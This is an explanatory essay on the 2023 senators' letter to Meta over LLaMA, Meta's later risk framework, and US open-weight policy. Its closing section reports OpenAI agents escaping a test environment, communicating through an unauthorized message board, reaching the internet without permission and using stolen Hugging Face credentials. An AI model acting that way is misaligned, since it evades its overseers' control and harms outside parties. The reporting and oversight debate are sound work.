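The 2025 version summed up the required response as "do not release" for high risk and "stop development" for critical risk. The 2026 version changed these to "deploy with mitigations" and "develop with mitigations". The wording changed more than the substance, because the earlier rules also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk.

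In their sixth question, the senators mentioned two possible grounds for withholding a model, its size and its skill at particular tasks. Meta chose the second. In its tests of hacking ability, for example, a model gets ten attempts at each simple challenge. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta treats its cyberattack risk as moderate or lower. If it solves 75% or more in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high and tests the model on realistic attacks on whole networks.

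The framework also avoids the weakness in Manning's defence of LLaMA, which used a rival's latest model as its baseline. The framework counts a catastrophe only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not cause it with existing tools if they had no general-purpose AI. That baseline stays fixed as models improve, so a large risk still counts even if different companies each add only a small part of it.

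But the rules would not have stopped most of what the senators feared from LLaMA. They cover only catastrophes involving cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. Fraud counts only if automation causes "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss", for example when a system runs tens of thousands of fake accounts. The letter's example of a note from someone pretending to be a "son" falls far below that level. The rules do not cover pornographic deepfakes or harassment, which Meta leaves to other company processes.

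The framework requires harder tests for models that anyone will be able to download. Meta's testers may remove the model's refusals, and they train it further in dangerous subjects to see how capable it could become. They must also assume that attackers can retrain it. This is a clear advance on Llama 2, where most of the published red-teaming tested what people could do by typing prompts.

Some of the standards are still modest. For one test of requests that could help someone develop biological weapons, Meta's example minimum is 80% safe answers or refusals, or 40% when testers use a range of known attacks. Meta says it may require a higher minimum where the risk is greater.

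The seventh question, on public documentation, has a better answer now than it did in 2023. Meta promises a preparedness report for each major release, open or closed, with test results, safeguards and the reasons for the release decision. In its report on the original Muse Spark, Meta disclosed that the model's chemical and biological capabilities had probably reached "high" before safeguards. The company judged its safeguards sufficient and used the model in its assistant, Meta AI. Meta was less candid in LLaMA's documentation about what a malicious user might gain.

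Muse Spark Open is a harder case because its weights are public. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training for this reason and that the model met the company's thresholds for release. It put detailed results in a model card, but the full evaluation report was only "available soon" when the weights went online, so any flaw outsiders found in the report would come too late to affect the release. The announcement also refers to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", so Meta may have applied different rules in October than in April.

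Independent checks would help, because Meta judges its own products and, according to Fortune, has been caught manipulating a model's published benchmark results. Zuckerberg has promised some oversight, and Axios reported that Meta's independent board will be able to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether models meet them.

### Users' posts and pirated books

In the eighth question, the senators asked whether Meta had trained LLaMA on anything from its users, such as Facebook posts or WhatsApp messages. None of the sources listed in the LLaMA paper is a Meta product. Some public posts may still have been included, because an archive of the web may contain copies of them. For Llama 2, Meta stated outright that the training data did not include data from its products or services, and it said much the same about Llama 3.

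The answer had changed by 2025, when Meta's model card for Llama 4 listed public Facebook and Instagram posts, and people's conversations with Meta AI, among the training data. This is directly relevant to the ninth question, about when Meta uses personal data for models it makes available to the public. Axios reported in August 2026 that Meta's policies let it train on nearly every interaction with its assistant, although it had recently added an incognito mode.

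The senators did not ask about copyrighted books, but that is where the most revealing evidence emerged. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued the company for training Llama models on their work. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal documents, which the senators' letter could not do. The evidence concerns different models:

- Books3, part of the first LLaMA's training data, contained pirated copies of books still under copyright.
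- Meta also downloaded books from Library Genesis, a pirate library. An internal memo recorded that staff had approval to use it for Llama 3, after the matter had gone up to Zuckerberg.
- In 2024 Meta used BitTorrent to download books from Anna's Archive, which gathers several pirate libraries. That was too late for either LLaMA or Llama 2.

On 25 June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on these authors' books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. He stressed that the authors had not shown that the models harmed the market for their books, and wrote that such copying would be illegal in many circumstances. He did not decide whether Meta had unlawfully shared books while downloading them by BitTorrent.

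### What is known and what is missing

| Question | Publicly known | Still unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment and vetting | More than 100,000 people asked for access; Meta set broad categories of applicant | How many it approved, how it checked them, and whether it assessed the risk of a leak |
| 2. Action after the leak | Meta sent takedown notices | Whether it identified the leaker or tracked fraud that used LLaMA |
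| 3. Safeguards in training | LLaMA had no safety training; Llama 2's chat models had a great deal | Whether Meta considered safety training for LLaMA |
| 4 and 5. Changed practice and alternatives | Meta opened Llama 2 to businesses, and now publishes some models and keeps others private | What it learned from the leak, whether it considered an API for LLaMA, and how it chooses which models to open |
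| 6 and 7. Withholding models and documentation | Meta has published risk thresholds since 2025 and promises a report for each major release | What rules, if any, applied in February 2023 |
| 8 and 9. Users' data | Meta said it used none for Llama 2 or Llama 3, but used public posts and chats with its assistant for Llama 4 | Whether any users' posts reached LLaMA through web archives |

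## The letter in the dispute over open weights

### Regulation by letter

Blumenthal and Hawley's letter proposed no rule, but Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who heard an "or else" in it, thought it could have the same effect as one. He told VentureBeat that it was a "nasty gram" meant to make a company reconsider, and called the tactic the "politics of intimidation". He expected lawmakers to pressure other developers next, along with the platforms that host open models or do business with their makers, and this worried him more than the letter itself. That pressure could make open models hard to publish even if Congress never voted on them, which he described as "regulating open source without formally regulating open source".

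If the senators hoped to frighten Meta into closing its models, they failed. Six weeks later, the company released Llama 2 on more permissive terms. But Meta is among the richest companies in the world, and a similar letter might have deterred a university group or a startup. A developer that decides not to publish a model leaves little trace, so this part of Thierer's argument is hard to refute. His prediction about platforms is easier to check. Hugging Face still hosted copies of the original LLaMA in 2026, and the known demands to remove them from websites came from Meta, not Congress.

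Two other critics questioned whose interests the letter served. Three weeks before it was sent, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, said he did not want to feed conspiracy theories, but that it "almost feels like OpenAI and Congress are working together now". Steven Weber, a political scientist at Berkeley, thought that Microsoft was "running scared" and acting through OpenAI. He recalled that Microsoft had called open-source software a "cancer" when Linux, a free operating system, threatened Windows.

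These are suspicions, and neither man gave evidence that OpenAI or Microsoft had any part in the letter. They also fit poorly with what Hawley said at a hearing seven weeks later. He pressed the head of Anthropic about Google's stake in that company, put Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at nearly 49%, and called the control of AI by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem". Thierer's own explanation does not require officials and companies to have coordinated. He said officials dislike open source because it is hard to control, and companies with closed products dislike it as competition, so it is an easy target for both. A senator who distrusts large companies can still support rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

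### The hearing of July 2023

That hearing took place on 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2 and four days after seven AI companies, including Meta, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. The subcommittee heard three witnesses: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which keeps the weights of its Claude models private; Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. All three wanted stronger regulation. Nobody from Meta or an open-source project testified, so the hearing was a poor test of the case for open weights.

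Blumenthal raised open source near the end of the hearing, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He called it a complicated issue and an extraordinary resource, but mentioned a version of Stable Diffusion that people had built to make sexual images without consent. He then cited the letter to Meta as an example of his cooperation with Hawley. He said Meta had released the first LLaMA "with not much consideration of risk". The second version came with more documentation of its safety work, but he suggested that business decisions may have driven the company.

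This was milder than the letter, in which the senators had said that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment. Blumenthal did not tell the witnesses whether Meta had answered the nine questions, although the deadline had passed almost six weeks earlier. His point about business was plausible, since Llama 2's licence allowed commercial use. But a company's motive for releasing a model, whether profit or science, is weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

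Bengio had brought up released weights in an earlier exchange about elections. He said anyone can take a large model that a company has made public and cheaply tune it for a task such as trolling. His immediate fix was to "avoid releasing more of these pretrained large models", which he thought governments could achieve because very few companies could train them. When Blumenthal turned to LLaMA, Bengio proposed something less drastic. He said that only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous, and that the government should define what counts as a dangerous system, keep updating the definition, and ensure careful evaluation before any future release.

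The proposed halt would have stopped Llama 2, while the proposed evaluation might well have cleared it, depending on a definition that Bengio left to the government. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI, like those in medicine. Universities could not afford to train the largest models, but a rich criminal might use their published code to train one.

Amodei was the only witness to judge the open models that already existed, and he did not share the senators' alarm about them. He said their risks were "relatively limited" and that, on a narrow view, he was not sure he had an objection. But the trend worried him. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological weapons with outside experts and found that AI tools could supply some of the missing knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that within two or three years they would supply all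 of it.

He also agreed with the senators that a developer can correct abuse only while it controls the model. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "it's entirely out of your hands". He said there might be ways to publish weights with safeguards that are harder to remove, and he wanted Congress to challenge supporters of open release to find them. He thought the term "open source" was misleading for what Meta was doing, because it usually brings to mind small developers rather than companies that spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

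Anthropic competes with Meta, which is a reason to be cautious about Amodei's warnings, but not about his admission that the existing models posed little risk. His forecast has held up fairly well, judging by the "high" chemical and biological risk rating that Meta gave Muse Spark before safeguards. That rating is Meta's estimate of what the model could contribute to making a weapon, not evidence that anyone has used a model to make one.

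Russell agreed with both men and added the problems of provenance and liability. He said that when a model's output causes harm, someone has to be able to trace the output to the model and find out where the model came from. On liability, he imagined a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label advising customers not to put too much in one place. If somebody bought several pounds and made a bomb, he argued, the label would not excuse the company. By this reasoning, the warnings in LLaMA's model card would not have excused Meta.

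The comparison only holds for models that are dangerous enough, and Amodei had just said that existing models were not. Russell himself admitted it was unclear where liability should lie. If a swindler had used LLaMA, a court might have had to choose among Meta, the person who posted the torrent, anyone who had retrained the model, and the swindler.

Russell had also proposed requiring companies to recall any system that breaks certain rules, for example by helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company can't recall weights that other people have already downloaded, so a rule meant to keep dangerous open models out of circulation has to apply before their release.

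### The senators' framework and bill

Blumenthal and Hawley proposed such a rule on 8 September 2023, in a framework for AI legislation. They had already introduced a narrower bill to make clear that AI companies could not use Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year.

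In the framework, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, the senators called for an independent body to license companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a developer would have to manage risks, test models before deploying them and report harmful incidents. The senators also called for companies to be liable for harm and for a direct ban on sexual deepfakes of real people, which would have covered the strongest example in their letter.

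The senators' proposals did not mention open source or released weights, although their letter to Meta three months earlier had been almost entirely about them. It is unclear whether LLaMA would have needed a licence, since it was much weaker than the only general-purpose model they gave as an example. Their proposal for export controls and other legal limits on the transfer of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries would have affected open weights more directly. Posting weights on a public website makes them available in every country, so a strict version of this rule would have ended open releases of advanced models. The senators did not say whether they intended that.

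The framework was only an outline. Two years later, on 29 September 2025, Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Senate, with Blumenthal as co-sponsor. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require every developer of an "advanced" system to take part and to hand over its code, training data and weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

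This time the senators explicitly addressed released weights. They defined deployment as giving anyone access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", including by releasing an open-source system. A gated release would also count, since the approved researchers receive the files. Under this definition, Meta's duties for a model like LLaMA would begin when it sent the weights to the first researcher, whether or not they later leaked.

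But the bill would not have applied to LLaMA itself, because it covers only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token of text. For the largest LLaMA, with 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, that gives:

6 × (65.2 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.5 × 10²³

The threshold is about 180 times the computing power used to train LLaMA, and it may exempt much newer open models as well. Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters for each token, so by the same method of estimation it would reach the threshold only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, more than 280 times as many as LLaMA. The estimate leaves out some of the later training that modern models receive, so the true total could be higher. Even so, a threshold based on computing power can miss an efficient model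 that is more capable than a wasteful one above the threshold.

The bill is also weaker than a licensing system. A developer would break the law by refusing to take part or withholding information, but one that cooperated could release its weights whatever the testers found. The Energy Department would write a report for the developer and recommend ways to contain the risks. Within 360 days of the law's enactment, it would also send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, which could include licensing, but Congress would have to pass another law to put the plan into effect.

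The bill also focuses on different dangers from the letter. The letter was mostly about what people might do with a model, such as fraud, spam, harassment and malware. Under the bill, the Energy Department would look for incidents that include loss of control, deception by an AI system, threats to critical infrastructure, and weapons in the hands of foreign adversaries or terrorists. The bill does not mention scams in which someone writes a note pretending to be the victim's son.

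The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the bill as proposed but not enacted in a copy it collected in February 2026, and Blumenthal was still describing what the bill "would" require that September. A much broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office has a part with nearly the same section headings, so the idea has at least one other supporter in the Senate. Neither the framework nor the bill mentions LLaMA or the letter. Both come from the same senators as the letter and address the same subject, but that does not show that the letter led to either.

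### From an American release to Chinese models

Other parts of the federal government were friendlier to open weights. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study, which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department, published in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency concluded that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with set thresholds, and act if the risks grew.

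NTIA asked about marginal risk, the comparison the senators had mostly left out of their letter. Its conclusion was close to Amodei's view in 2023 that existing models were tolerable but future ones might not be. But the LLaMA leak shows a weakness in its approach. If monitoring does not reveal that a model is dangerous until after its developer has published the weights, the government can restrict later models but cannot withdraw that one.

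The Trump administration went from tolerating open weights to promoting them. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House argued that open models help startups, researchers, and businesses that cannot send sensitive data to an outside company. It also wanted American open models to become a standard around the world. The plan left the decision to publish a model's weights to its developer. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, introduced two months later, would have attached conditions to that decision for the largest models.

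The White House was thinking of China, and in the same plan it told the Commerce Department to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. This was a change from 2023, when Russell told the Senate Judiciary subcommittee at its July hearing that Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" that were not nearly as good as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He also said that Americans had slightly overstated the threat.

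By late 2026, American companies were choosing Chinese open models for their own products. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the practice, which The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and found that companies liked the models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize. They called the practice a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

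In 2023 the senators worried about what people might do with weights from an American company, whereas the House chairs worried about what might happen to Americans who depended on weights from China. Limiting American releases would not address the chairs' concern, and could make the problem worse by leaving companies with fewer domestic models to choose from. William Falcon raised part of this difficulty in June 2023, when he asked what the US government could do about the Emirati model: "Tell the UAE they can't make the model public?" The government cannot do that, but it can restrict where Americans use a foreign model, as the chairs proposed. Their proposal is closer to Christopher Manning's idea of regulating the uses of a technology than to the senators' concern with its release.

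Dependence on Chinese models does not remove the older worry about criminal misuse. A criminal can download an American open model as easily as a Chinese one, and a subsidy for American models would give criminals more models to choose from.

### Hawley's letter to OpenAI

Hawley sent another letter on 9 September 2026, this time to a company that had kept its weights private. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Hawley, who now led a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation. *Scoop* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that he sent Altman 16 questions about the incident and OpenAI's response, and asked for a wide range of documents, all by 1 October. He wanted internal communications, technical details and the reasons for the leadership's decisions, according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging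 Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). He also asked who is liable "when AI goes rogue".

Hawley had much more evidence than in 2023, when the senators had to infer Meta's carelessness from a model card and a research paper. OpenAI had published its own account, though he complained that it had redacted important details. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, summarized the timeline. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet without permission, but did not understand what this meant. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests in July, and the agents soon set up the message board again. They found and used Hugging Face credentials between 10 and 12 July, but OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity only on 19 July. Hawley called the decision to continue testing "reckless".

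The incident complicates the senators' 2023 argument that a developer can respond better when it controls the model. The main agent ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, so the company had all the control that Meta gave up with LLaMA, but it still missed the attack for a week. Once OpenAI understood the problem, it used that control to pause part of the training of its most advanced models, while Meta had no comparable option after the leak.

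Blumenthal wrote to Altman separately on the same day. He asked seven questions, with answers due on 24 September (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). One was whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood Research, the outside groups that examined the incident, could see. Others were about earlier incidents, the websites the agents had used, and the company's decision to release a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, that was harder to monitor. He argued that OpenAI's conduct showed the need for the independent audits in his and Hawley's bill. Neither senator's questions were about open weights.

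OpenAI has published no known reply to Hawley's 16 questions, though it may have answered privately. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). OpenAI had also pointed to published material when it answered an earlier letter from House members, according to a follow-up from the Office of Representative Casar. Hawley held a hearing on rogue AI agents on 30 September, the day before his deadline. He said he had invited Altman to testify and Altman had declined (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026).
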